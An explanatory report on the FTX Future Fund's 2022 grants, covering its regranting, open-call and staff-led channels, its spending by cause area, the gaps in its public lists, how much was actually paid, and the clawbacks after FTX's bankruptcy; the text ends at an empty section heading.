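# How much the FTX Future Fund committed in 2022, and to which causes

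## What the Future Fund was and how it counted its money

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that gave grants to and invested in projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened on 28 February 2022 with money from the founders and senior staff of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas. It stopped work that November, when FTX collapsed. By then it had become a major funder of AI safety (research, policy and training aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI), biosecurity (work to prevent or withstand pandemics and biological attacks) and effective altruism, the movement to which its leaders belonged. By the end of June 2022 it had approved 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

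### The people, the ideas and the foundation

The FTX Future Fund (2022) named a team of four in its launch statement. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had come from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety. William MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Leopold Aschenbrenner had only just finished university and is now better known for his later career. Goldman (2025), in *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund shows*, describes him as an AI researcher turned hedge fund manager. Avital Balwit had joined by the end of June.

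Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of them also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, since most of the people whose lives are at stake may not have been born yet. That view can justify spending to prevent anything that could cut the future short, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes human control.

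The Future Fund put such existential risks above all other causes, as Fortune (2022) reported that effective altruists tend to do. That description is too broad for the whole movement, and even for FTX's own giving, part of which went to global poverty and animal welfare through a separate programme. When a reader of the Future Fund's launch statement asked why it left out animals, the staff replied that animals matter morally too, but that humanity's course was the main thing a funder could influence for the sake of people or animals.

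The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, which started in February 2021. Most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, who had decided at 20 to "earn to give", meaning to make as much money as he could and donate it. Three colleagues also made major contributions: Caroline Ellison, who ran the affiliated trading firm Alameda Research; Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX; and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

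The Future Fund's grants could come from more than one legal entity. When an applicant asked which entity would send the money, Beckstead answered that it depended. It could be the non-profit FTX Foundation Inc., a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor recommends gifts) belonging to one of the board members, or something else if the project was a business. Administrators at several universities asked in the same thread for the foundation's full name, address or proof of charitable status, because they could not process an application without them. The fund's totals therefore count what one small team approved, and they need not match the accounts of any single legal entity.

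### Three channels, and how a grant got through each

In the spring of 2022, some effective altruists worried that the new money was moving too fast. Beckstead replied in May, and the FTX Future Fund's *Some clarifications on the Future Fund’s approach to grantmaking* describes how a typical grant was approved. A staff member or an outside recommender proposed it. A staff member then screened it for red flags and, where needed, discussed legal risk, bad publicity, harm to the community or interference with other funders with colleagues. Technical experts reviewed it if the subject required it. A second staff member had to endorse it, and someone reviewed it independently before final sign-off.

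Staff-led grants followed that path most simply. The fund's own staff came across grants and investments they thought good, and had made 25 of them by June, including most of the very large ones. The progress report that the FTX Future Fund (2022) posted at the end of that month treats them as ordinary philanthropy, a continuation of Beckstead's earlier work at Open Philanthropy. The fund was mainly interested that year in testing new ways of giving money away, which it did through the other two channels.

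Through its regranting programme, the fund gave more than 100 people outside its staff, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars from which to propose grants over about six months. In announcing the programme, the FTX Future Fund (2022) asked them for ideas it would otherwise miss, and warned that it was less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already routinely supported. Regrantors could not send money themselves. They submitted recommendations, which staff typically reviewed within 72 hours, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The fund then paid the recipients of approved grants.

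In one case, a regrantor came across a paper by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student, on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons. The regrantor proposed a grant for Leach to work full time on biosecurity policy, and the fund approved it within 24 hours. Leach, who had not yet answered a job offer from a law firm, took the grant.

Outsiders chose the regrants, but by the staff's account these mostly reflected the fund's own priorities. Staff estimated that about 80% of the regranted money went to projects they would probably have been happy to support without deferring to the regrantor. This was the fund's assessment of its own program, made after only a few months. The fund paid regrantors partly by the volume of their grantmaking, which could have encouraged them to spend for the sake of it. It doesn't seem to have had that effect on all of them, since more than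 half had made no grants by June. The fund never planned to publish regrantors' names, so the public could not check who had recommended which grants.

The open call was a public application round that ran from 28 February to 21 March 2022. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and two people read each one. First reviewers scored them out of ten, and 20% of applications got a six or better. The fund supported 18% of that group, or roughly 60 of the 69 applications it funded in all. Two or more specialists in the field also gave a view on most of the successful applications. A large majority of applicants had an answer within about two weeks, but hardly any of those the fund turned down learned why.

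The fund's rules set a minimum request of $100,000, but six of the 69 open-call grants were for less than $50,000. The fund must have reduced some requests or waived the minimum.

### The areas of interest

The fund sorted everything it approved into ten named areas of interest and an "Other" category. The staff said that the list was in no order of priority, and that they disagreed about what the order should be. Several of the examples below come from Beckstead (2022), *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, which published prize-winning suggestions from the public, labelled by area.

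| Area of interest | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | Making advanced AI safe, through technical research, policy and training; for example, better data for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend |
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | Preventing pandemics and biological attacks, and helping civilisation to rebuild after a disaster; protective equipment, vaccines, durable archives of knowledge |
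| Economic Growth | Raising long-run prosperity; one suggestion was a worldwide campaign against lead paint |
| Effective Altruism | Building up the movement itself, with conferences, student groups, offices and translations |
| Empowering Exceptional People | Finding unusually talented people and giving them money, training or contacts |
| Epistemic Institutions | Forecasting, data and other ways for society to know and reason better |
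| Great Power Relations | Lowering the risk of war between the most powerful states |
| Research That Can Help Us Improve | Studies of what to fund and of how well past grants turned out |
| Space Governance | Rules for what states and companies do in space |
| Values and Reflective Processes | How a society examines and improves its values, including what it might owe to conscious machines |
| Other | Whatever fitted nowhere else |

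The counts for the eleven categories in the grant tables add up to 262, the total number of grants and investments, so each one was counted in a single category, even if it served several causes. In the ideas competition, by contrast, a suggestion could have several labels. For example, a proposal to campaign for the interests of digital minds had three: Artificial Intelligence, Values and Reflective Processes, and Effective Altruism.

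Because the FTX Future Fund made so few large grants, how it classified a single one could substantially change an area's total. The largest regrant it described in June was $5 million to Ought, a research group, for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. A tool that helps people find and weigh evidence would fit under Epistemic Institutions. But the fund justified the grant by its value for AI alignment, and all the regrants under Epistemic Institutions came to only about $4 million, so Ought's grant cannot be there. It is almost certainly under Artificial Intelligence, where it makes up a quarter of the $20 million the fund had approved for that area by June. If the fund had filed it under Epistemic Institutions, that area's total would have been $13 million instead of $8 million, and the total for Artificial Intelligence would have been $15 million.

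### Commitments, disbursements and investments

The grants described as "made" in the June report were in practice commitments, meaning grants or investments that the fund had approved and promised, whether or not it had sent the money. A disbursement is money that reached the recipient. For example, one regrant was $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, to pay two people to work on immigration and AI policy for three years. The full $1 million counted as a commitment in June 2022. If the federation had received only the first year's share by November, the disbursement would have been a third of that amount.

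Payments could also differ from commitments because some commitments were ceilings. The fund promised "up to" $490,000 to the ML Safety Scholars Program, a summer course in machine learning and AI safety, and would have paid less if the course had cost less. On the other hand, the June total leaves out about $25 million in grants that the fund had not settled but thought it would probably make soon. In November, the gap between commitments and payments became what mattered most to recipients. The staff resigned, writing in a letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

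The totals also add together grants and investments. A grant is a gift, while an investment buys a stake in a company, or some other claim on its future earnings, and may return a profit. Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund*, a copy of the fund's launch page, confirms that the fund was open to both non-profits and for-profits. SecureBio, which works on screening synthetic DNA and on early warning of new pathogens, received a grant of $1.2 million. HelixNano, a start-up developing a Covid-19 vaccine meant to work against all variants, received an investment of $10 million. Press coverage often failed to distinguish the two. Fortune's (2022) account of the collapse called the HelixNano money an award and listed it among the fund's notable grants.

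The fund's public lists also cannot be expected to add up to its totals. The website showed only public grants, with regrants on a separate page, and the entries changed. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, had been on the site on 31 August 2022 but had since disappeared. The same reader found a grant to Michael Robkin, for protective equipment, on the full list but under neither the open call nor the staff-led grants.

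### Money that was not the fund's

Bankman-Fried and his companies also gave money through several other routes, which don't belong in the fund's totals. The FTX Foundation's other programmes were the closest to the fund. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists FTX Climate, which paid for climate research and for making the exchange carbon-neutral; a fellowship that brought effective altruists to the Bahamas; and FTX Community, which covered global poverty, animal welfare and outreach. The exchange also made gifts directly. In the week before the fund opened, it gave $25 to every Ukrainian registered on its platform, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*.

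Building a Stronger Future was a separate foundation belonging to Bankman-Fried's family. It funded journalism, including pandemic reporting at the American newsroom ProPublica, which is easy to confuse with the Future Fund's biosecurity work. Bankman-Fried's political donations were also separate, and went to candidates and campaign committees, which American law bars tax-exempt charities from supporting.

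After the bankruptcy, these distinctions mattered less to FTX's new managers, who sought to recover donations made by both the exchange and Bankman-Fried, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Lokmat Times' *FTX seeks to recover donations made by exchange and Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). But they greatly affect any estimate of what the Future Fund spent on AI. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* repeats a New York Times total of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to AI organisations, but $500 million of that was the 2022 investment in the AI developer Anthropic, which did not come from the fund.

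## The June 2022 report: 262 grants worth $132 million

The FTX Future Fund published a full breakdown of its giving only once, in a progress report dated 30 June 2022, four months after it opened. Of the $132 million it had approved by then, $34 million was for effective altruism, $30 million for biosecurity and $20 million for AI. A small number of very large commitments produced those shares, so a few different decisions would have changed them a lot. The breakdown is hard to check because by late July the fund had named the recipients of only about $91 million.

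### The division by area

The percentages below come from dividing the fund's rounded amounts by $132 million and its counts by 262.

| Area of interest | Grants and investments | Share of grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism | 61 | 23% | $34M | 26% |
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | 30 | 11% | $30M | 23% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 76 | 29% | $20M | 15% |
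| Other | 17 | 6% | $16M | 12% |
| Empowering Exceptional People | 18 | 7% | $10M | 8% |
| Epistemic Institutions | 21 | 8% | $8M | 6% |
| Economic Growth | 9 | 3% | $7M | 5% |
| Values and Reflective Processes | 13 | 5% | $3M | 2% |
| Great Power Relations | 6 | 2% | $2M | 2% |
| Research That Can Help Us Improve | 4 | 2% | $1M | 1% |
| Space Governance | 7 | 3% | under $1M | under 1% |
| All areas | 262 | 100% | $132M | 100% |

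AI received 76 grants, more than any other area, but only 15% of the money. The average AI commitment was about $260,000, compared with $1 million in biosecurity.

Part of the reason is that AI safety research can be very cheap. A young researcher needs a salary and perhaps some computing time, and the fund made many grants of that kind. Thomas Kwa got $37,500 for three months of AI safety research. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for a summer of research and study, mostly in AI safety. In biosecurity, the fund paid for laboratory work and clinical trials. It invested $10 million in the vaccine start-up HelixNano, more than 260 times the size of Kwa's grant.

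The amounts are therefore a better guide to how the fund divided its resources, and the counts to how many people it was drawing into each field. Neither measures how important the staff thought a cause was, since they could have considered AI the most important problem and still found few ways to spend $10 million on it at once.

### Who moved the money

Outsiders originated about 90% of the 262 grants and investments, but the 25 that the fund's own staff found came to $73 million, or 55% of the total.

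| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 (64%) | 69 (26%) | 25 (10%) |
| Amount | $31M (23%) | $27M (20%) | $73M (55%) |
| Average size | $185,000 | $390,000 | $2.9M |
| Effective Altruism | $7M | $3M | $24M |
| Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe | $1M | $12M | $18M |
| Artificial Intelligence | $11M | $5M | $5M |

The mix of causes also differed by channel. Regrantors put 35% of their money into AI and about 3% into biosecurity. The open call put 44% into biosecurity and 19% into AI. Staff gave a third of their money to effective altruism and 7% to AI in a single commitment.

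So the fund's overall shares depended partly on how much each channel had spent by June. AI got 15% of the total because the channel that gave it the smallest share was by far the largest. If staff-led grants had totalled $30 million with the same mix of causes, AI's share would have been about 20%.

### Why a few decisions set the shares

Forty-one commitments of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million, or 83% of the money. The fund also made 119 grants of less than $50,000. These were almost half of all grants but totaled only about $2 million, so excluding them would not change any large area's share by more than a percentage point or two.

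Even in regranting, which the fund had designed to spread decisions among many people, 11 of the 168 grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. Grants led by the fund's staff of about five were more concentrated, with 16 of them totaling $71 million, more than half of all the money the fund had approved.

The five largest commitments with named recipients were:

- $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes grants of its own on long-term issues
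- $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups
- $10 million to HelixNano
- $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship, which gives scholarships to talented high school students
- $5 million to Ought, for its research assistant Elicit

Together they came to about $49 million, or 37% of the total. Each seems to have fallen in a different category. Longview accounted for nearly all of "Other", Atlas for half of Empowering Exceptional People, the Centre for Effective Altruism for 41% of its category, HelixNano for a third of biosecurity and Ought for a quarter of AI.

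Without those five commitments, effective altruism and biosecurity would have tied at about $20 million each, with AI third at $15 million. "Other" would have dropped from fourth place to almost nothing. In the published table, effective altruism led biosecurity by $4 million, less than a third of what the fund gave to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The shares of 26%, 23% and 15% show what the staff and their advisers had found and approved in four months, and are not a statement of the fund's priorities. The fund said in its launch announcement that it had no programme officers for particular areas and wanted to keep a broad focus until it knew where the good projects were.

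The areas' shares of the money could also have changed quickly. The grants still pending in June came to about $25 million, more than the AI total. If all of that had gone to AI, the area would have moved from third place to first, with 29% of the money. In July the fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a non-profit that publishes statistics on living standards, health and other global problems. A grant for data would fit naturally under Epistemic Institutions, and if counted there, this one would have nearly doubled what the fund had approved for that area by June. Bloomberg Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Seen in All Corners of Empire* (2022) reports that Our World in Data turned the money down.

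### How precise the figures are

The counts are consistent throughout. For all eleven categories, the regrants, open-call grants and staff-led grants add up exactly to the overall number.

The amounts match less closely. The three channels add up to $21 million for AI, but the overall table lists $20 million. The channels add up to $31 million for Biosecurity and $7 million for Epistemic Institutions, where the table lists $30 million and $8 million. Rounding is enough to explain all three differences. For example, if the AI commitments were $10.6 million from regrantors, $4.7 million from the open call and $4.6 million from staff, they would round to $11 million, $5 million and $5 million, which add up to $21 million, but their actual total of $19.9 million would round to $20 million.

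The fund reported the total for its 69 open-call grants as $26 million in its summary and $27 million in its detailed account. The second figure is right if the staff rounded the fund's other totals to the nearest million. An overall total that rounds to $132 million is at least $131.5 million, while regrants that round to $31 million are at most $31.5 million and staff-led grants that round to $73 million are at most $73.5 million. That leaves at least $26.5 million for the open call, which rounds to $27 million. Somebody probably dropped the decimals in the summary instead of rounding.

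Rounding matters little for the large areas. AI's share could be anywhere from 14.7% to 15.6%, a difference too small to draw conclusions from. For the smallest areas, the uncertainty is serious. Great Power Relations, listed at "$2M", could have received anywhere from $1.5 million to almost $2.5 million. The seven space governance grants totaled less than $1 million, but the tables don't show how much less.

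The staff gave the regranting figures as of mid-June, two weeks before they published the report. Regrants went through in about 72 hours, so the true total on 30 June was probably somewhat higher.

### What the public list left out

A copy of the fund's public grant lists from 27 July 2022 has 112 entries, each with a recipient, an amount and a short description. The 46 regrants add up to $14,459,100 and the other 66 entries to $76,803,580, for a total of $91,262,680. The 112 entries are 43% of the grants in the June report and account for 69% of the money.

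| Size of commitment | Approved by June | Named on the July list | Not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 119, for $2M | 14, for $0.5M | 105, for about $1.5M |
| $50,000 to $499,999 | 102, for $20M | 69, for $15.1M | 33, for about $5M |
| $500,000 or more | 41, for $109M | 29, for $75.7M | 12, for about $33M |
| All sizes | 262, for $132M | 112, for $91.3M | 150, for about $41M |

The rows in the last column add up to slightly less than $41 million because the fund's own rounded amounts for the three sizes add up to $131 million.

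The June report also describes a $200,000 regrant, missing from the July list, to the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute for Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates. Including it reduces the unexplained amount to about $40.5 million.

Most of the missing entries are small, and the fund may have left out students and other individuals to protect their privacy. But most of the missing money, about $33 million, went into just 12 commitments averaging nearly $3 million each, which student privacy cannot explain. Some of these might have been investments with confidential terms, or grants that the recipients had asked to announce themselves. The fund gave no reasons in its report, so these explanations are guesses.

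The gap could also be larger than it looks. The list is about a month newer than the June report, so some of its entries may be grants the fund approved in July. Each of those would leave more of the $132 million without a named recipient.

#### Where the missing money was

The omission matters most for AI. The staff made one AI commitment, of about $5 million, and no grant on the list matches it. Ought's grant was the same size, but it was a regrant. The Atlas Fellowship's $5 million was staff-led, but staff-led grants under Empowering Exceptional People also came to $5 million, and Atlas alone would account for that. So a quarter of the AI total almost certainly went to a recipient the fund had not named. Ought and this unknown recipient together received half of all the AI money, and the other 74 AI grants shared the remaining $10 million.

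The list is also missing at least one large biosecurity commitment. Staff made three commitments in biosecurity, worth $18 million. Of that, $10 million was for HelixNano, which leaves about $8 million for the other two. The two next-largest biosecurity entries on the list are investments of $3.6 million in AVECRIS, which works on genetic vaccines, and $2 million in Sherlock Biosciences, which works on diagnostic tests. Even if both were staff-led, they total only $5.6 million.

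Regranting was the least open channel. The list covers 46 of the 168 regrants and less than half of the regranted money, compared with about three quarters of the money from the other two channels combined. Six unnamed regrants of $500,000 or more total about $13.5 million. The fund had also decided not to publish regrantors' names, so it had disclosed neither the recommender nor the recipient for more than half of the regranted money.

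#### What that prevents

Readers can use the list to confirm that the fund made most of the very large commitments it described, but not how it divided the money by area. Nobody outside the fund could reproduce the totals of $20 million for AI or $30 million for biosecurity by adding up the named grants. Outsiders also couldn't judge whether staff had classified the missing grants sensibly, check those grants for conflicts of interest, or work out how much of the missing money was investments.

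The fund's grant total became harder to check after FTX collapsed. *FTX Future Fund's website is down, ftx.tghp.co.uk still seems to work* (vipulnaik, 2022) reported that the fund's website stopped working in December 2022. A June version survived on the server of a company that appeared to have designed the site. Another forum user pointed out that the fund had last updated the real site in September, when the total was higher. Anyone comparing the two versions without checking their dates could mistake three months of new grants for an error in the June accounts.

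### What the staff concluded about each channel

By June the staff liked regranting best of the three channels, which mattered for where the next money would go. They thought that most regrants went to projects they would not otherwise have known about, and that these were about as good as the projects they funded in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, even counting the one-off work of setting it up.

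The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regrantors, and they had used $31 million of it. Some had spent their whole budgets and received more. If regrantors had committed the remaining $69 million or so in the same proportions, about $24 million would have gone to AI and only $2 million to biosecurity. With nothing else changed, AI would then have overtaken biosecurity in the fund's totals. This is a rough projection, since Ought's grant alone made up almost half of the AI money that regrantors had moved. But it suggests that the way the fund distributed money could shift it between causes even if nobody at the fund changed their mind about the causes.

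The staff were less impressed by the open call. It took about twice as long as they had hoped, and they estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. They had wanted to attract founders from outside the field, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working on the same problems. The fund had also encouraged applicants to think big, and some asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once, when the staff wanted projects that could start small and grow if they succeeded.

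Biosecurity was the exception, as the open call there brought in projects that the staff might otherwise have missed, including better protective equipment, ways of sterilising surfaces and work to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Outsiders brought in $12 million of biosecurity projects through the open call and $1 million through regranting. The staff nevertheless had no plans for another open call in the next few months.

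Readers on the EA Forum questioned whether the test had been fair. One argued that three weeks was too short for somebody with a full-time job and no connection to effective altruism to develop a fundable idea. Another had first heard of the fund in mid-April, after applications had closed, despite knowing effective altruists and following Bankman-Fried on Twitter. These are good objections, because the fund had learned only that one three-week call, promoted on Twitter, attracted few new founders, and a longer call might have attracted more.

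A third reader asked whether the comparison of value for time included regrantors' hours. The question is fair because regranting moves the search for projects from staff to more than 100 other people, whom the fund also paid, and the figure for staff time per dollar leaves out their work. But that figure also leaves out the time that more than 1,600 unsuccessful applicants spent on the open call.

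The staff had expected their own grants to go to good projects with little room for growth, and thought that other funders would largely have supported the best ones anyway. They reported that experience had mostly confirmed this. If they were right, some of the $73 million in staff-led grants, the largest part of the fund's giving, replaced money that the recipients would have found elsewhere. In that case, the fund's effect on each cause was smaller than its totals suggest, especially in effective altruism, which received a third of the staff-led money. The staff planned to keep making such grants in the background while they tried out prizes and recruited founders for projects they wanted to see.

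## The planned budget, the September totals and what was paid

The Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and thought it could distribute up to $1 billion. By 1 September it had probably committed about $210 million, although most press reports put the total at $160 million. Roughly $90 million of what it promised seems never to have reached the recipients. FTX's bankruptcy estate later recovered some of the money they had received.

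### The plan for 2022

In its launch statement, the FTX Future Fund promised at least $100 million in 2022 and "potentially a lot more", depending on how many outstanding opportunities it found. It said it could "in principle" deploy $1 billion. It did not divide either sum among causes.

Bankman-Fried looked able to afford the higher figure of $1 billion. Gamboa (2022) cites an estimate that he was worth $24 billion earlier that year, so it would have been about 4% of his fortune.

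The fund passed its $100 million minimum within four months. By the end of June it had approved $132 million, 13% of its $1 billion maximum. At the same pace, it would have committed about $330 million by the end of December. To reach $1 billion, it would have needed 58 more commitments after June the size of its largest named one, $15 million for Longview Philanthropy.

The staff had hoped for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and thought recruiting founders for them might become their main work in 2022. By the end of June, this part of the plan, which might have absorbed several hundred million dollars, had hardly started. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that they had only begun planning and recruiting for one start-up of their own, and that their prizes were still early drafts.

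By mid-June, about 40% of the way through their six-month programme, regrantors had also used only $31 million of the more than $100 million that the fund had reserved for them. By 1 September, with a month to go, they had used a little over $50 million. Counting the whole reserve as committed therefore gives roughly twice the amount they had used by then.

### What observers projected

In *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, Lindmark (2022) used the $100 million minimum to estimate how much the fund would change longtermist giving. He wrote in March, while his organisation was preparing an application to the fund, and warned that he was doing "napkin math".

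Lindmark started with GiveWell, which recommends charities working mostly on global health and expected $500 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. GiveWell had been getting about half of Open Philanthropy's money, so he inferred that Open Philanthropy would give about $1 billion in total. He assumed that 20% of this, or $200 million, would go to longtermist causes, and that other longtermist donors would give a fifth of that amount, or $40 million. If the Future Fund gave $100 million, it would have supplied about 29% of all longtermist giving.

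Lindmark also considered what would happen if Open Philanthropy kept its longtermist grants at around $100 million. Other donors would then have given $20 million, and the Future Fund's share would have been about 45%.

A reader pointed out that this was a lower bound, since the fund might give much more than $100 million, and it did. If we put the fund's giving at $210 million and keep the same assumptions about everyone else, its share would have been between 47% and 64%. The range is wide because Lindmark was guessing at Open Philanthropy's plans, which affect the share as much as the Future Fund's do.

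*Historical EA funding data* (Maule, 2022) compiles the public grant records of effective altruist funders, including the June figures, and estimates totals for the whole of 2022. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants with a delay, so Maule divided its published 2022 total by 0.49, the share of its grants dated January to June in earlier years. His spreadsheet listed $139.5 million for longtermist causes so far that year and projected about $200 million for the full year. A reader calculated that $97 million of the $139.5 million came from FTX and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Maule listed another $35 million from FTX under effective altruism's own infrastructure, which he expected to grow to $41.6 million.

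Maule's method for the Future Fund seems to have been simpler. Adding the $25 million still pending in June would have brought the fund's total from $132 million to $157 million. If the $35 million for infrastructure had grown in the same proportion, it would have reached $41.6 million, exactly his figure. The $97 million for longtermist causes would have reached about $115 million. Open Philanthropy's $42.5 million divided by 0.49 is about $87 million, and adding that to the $115 million gives $202 million, very close to his projection.

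If this reconstruction is right, Maule assumed that the fund would approve nothing in the second half of the year beyond what it already had in hand. That was far too cautious, since the fund had passed $157 million by 1 September even by the lowest published total. He called his estimates for 2022 "a bit speculative", and they are best read as a record of what people expected that summer. A later update of the series, also called *Historical EA funding data* (2025), draws on the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and several others, but not on the Future Fund's lists, so it has no final figure to replace the projection.

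### $160 million or $210 million

In autumn 2022 the fund's website listed a total of more than $160 million as of 1 September. Journalists generally took this figure to cover all of the fund's giving. Kahn (2022) wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund had awarded $160 million in grants. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Lokmat Times, reported that the fund had committed more than $160 million to over 110 non-profits by the end of September.

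ChainCatcher, a Chinese crypto news site, gave a different account in *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Citing official information from the fund, it reported that staff had committed more than $160 million and that regrantors had promised more than $50 million in addition.

ChainCatcher was probably right. The fund listed regrants on a separate web page, and a reader who had studied the site understood that everything on the main grants page should have come from the open call or the staff. A total taken from the main page alone would therefore leave out $50 million in regrants.

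The two totals also imply very different growth in the fund's commitments over the summer. The table compares each total with the June report, assuming in both cases that regranting had reached $50 million. The June regranting figure is from mid-month, so the growth took place over nine to eleven weeks.

| | If $160M covered everything | If $160M left out regranting |
|---|---|---|
| Total on 1 September | $160M | $210M |
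| Growth since June | $28M | $78M |
| Growth in regranting | about $19M | about $19M |
| Growth outside regranting | about $9M | about $59M |
| Average growth per week | about $3M | $7M to $9M |

The fund approved an average of $7.6 million a week between its launch and the end of June. If the total was $210 million, the fund then continued at about that rate, but if it was $160 million, the fund slowed by more than half.

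A slowdown is possible, since the open call had closed. Although the June total plus the $25 million of likely grants comes to $157 million, close to $160 million, regrantors had added about $19 million over the summer, which leaves only $9 million for everything else. Most of the grants that staff had expected to make soon would have had to fall through or be regrants themselves.

For the larger total to be right, the fund must have committed about $59 million outside regranting, which is a lot for one summer. The grants already pending in June could account for $25 million of it, and the fund's July offer to Our World in Data for perhaps another $7.5 million. The remaining $26 million or so would be about nine grants of the size that staff typically made. Staff had made 25 grants in the previous four months, so this seems quite possible.

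The grants named on the regrants page totaled about $32 million by November, up from $14.5 million in July, when the page covered less than half of the regranted money. The true figure could therefore well be above $50 million.

The $210 million isn't a final total, because the fund kept working for another ten weeks. At its earlier pace, it would have committed about $75 million more before FTX collapsed. It updated its public list only once a quarter and never published the next update.

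The totals also included some money that recipients turned down. Max Roser, the director of Our World in Data, told Kahn that its trustees had rejected its grant after due diligence. MITRE, an American research organisation, turned down $485,000 for work on bioweapon security and told Bloomberg News that it had asked the fund to take the grant off its website. The fund had evidently listed some offers before the recipients had accepted them. The two rejected grants come to about $8 million, or 4% of the $210 million if the fund was still counting both on 1 September.

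### How much reached the recipients

In their resignation letter of 10 November, which Fortune (2022) quoted, the staff did not say how much of the committed money would go unpaid. The only published estimate comes from an anonymous person familiar with the fund, who told Bloomberg News that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid.

If the fund had committed $210 million, the $90 million unpaid was 43% of the total, and recipients got about $120 million. If it had committed only $160 million, 56% was unpaid and recipients got about $70 million. The $90 million is a November figure, so any commitments made after 1 September would raise the estimate of what the fund paid. About $120 million is more likely, but that estimate depends heavily on one unnamed source.

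The FTX Foundation's own statements leave it unclear how much was paid. In October 2022 it said that it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. If that $90 million had already been sent, then an estimate of $70 million is too low, and $120 million is reasonable after allowing for payments in the following weeks. However, the named grants on the fund's public lists in July had added up to $91 million. The foundation may have been quoting that total, in which case its $90 million figure is not evidence of how much had been paid.

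A month later, Gamboa reported a claim of $190 million from the foundation and related non-profits, across all their causes. The same article describes the Future Fund's planned $100 million as additional, which probably counts some of the money twice.

Bloomberg News tried to contact each of the roughly 200 recipients on the fund's website, but many declined to talk or did not reply. Among those that replied, 1Day Sooner, which works on pandemic preparedness and access to vaccines, had received all of its $350,000 in August, while others had received little or nothing. ABI (2023), the American Bankruptcy Institute's news page, summarised a Reuters report that some researchers at leading universities never got their promised funds, while others were trying to repay grants before they could be ordered to.

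Payment by instalments explains much of this. In the clearest example, from outside the fund, the Bankman-Fried family's foundation promised ProPublica $5 million in February 2022 and sent the first part that month. The rest was due in April 2023 and April 2024, but by then there was no money. Recipients of the Future Fund's multi-year grants faced the same risk.

That makes it risky to apply a single payment rate to every area. If the fund usually paid small grants all at once, it may have paid a larger share of its commitments in an area with many students and individual researchers than in one with long institutional grants. But a few multi-million-dollar commitments dominated most areas, so the share paid would depend far more on whether the fund paid those on time. No published source divides the payments by area, so multiplying the $20 million that the fund had approved for AI by 57%,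 for example, would give a precise-looking figure with almost no evidence to support it.

### What the bankruptcy estate recovered

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its new managers soon asked for donations back. In a clawback, a bankrupt company's estate recovers money that the company paid out before its bankruptcy. An estate can sometimes reclaim a gift even from a charity that did nothing wrong, if the company was insolvent when it gave the money and got nothing of similar value in return. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried had stolen from FTX's customers. His spokesperson maintained that the donations had come from trading profits, not customers' deposits, according to Lokmat Times.

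Recipients who thought they were dealing with a charitable foundation could find that they had taken money directly from a bankrupt company whose creditors now wanted it. 1Day Sooner had received an earlier $25,000 from the Future Fund by wire from North Dimension Inc., one of the more than 130 entities in the bankruptcy. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that millions of dollars of the fund's money had come from a bankrupt subsidiary.

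The estate struggled to establish what FTX had given. The donations came from many sources under many different agreements, according to the excerpt in AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried’s Charitable Donations* (2023). FTX's bookkeeping probably made this harder. The FTX Examiner (2024), whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review the investigations of the company, found that its main accountants had kept the daily books of FTX Trading and Alameda in QuickBooks. That software is meant for small businesses, but the two companies were handling billions of dollars.

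The examiner also gave the best available figure for recoveries, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quoted for affected charities. By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. Its lawyers listed over 1,200 charitable donations, pursued the largest first, and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth.

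This $70 million covers donations from the whole FTX group, so it cannot simply be subtracted from the Future Fund's payments. The list of 1,200 donations is more than four times as long as the fund's list of 262 commitments in June 2022. Money from the fund's investments is probably not included, because the examiner was counting gifts.

#### Who gave money back

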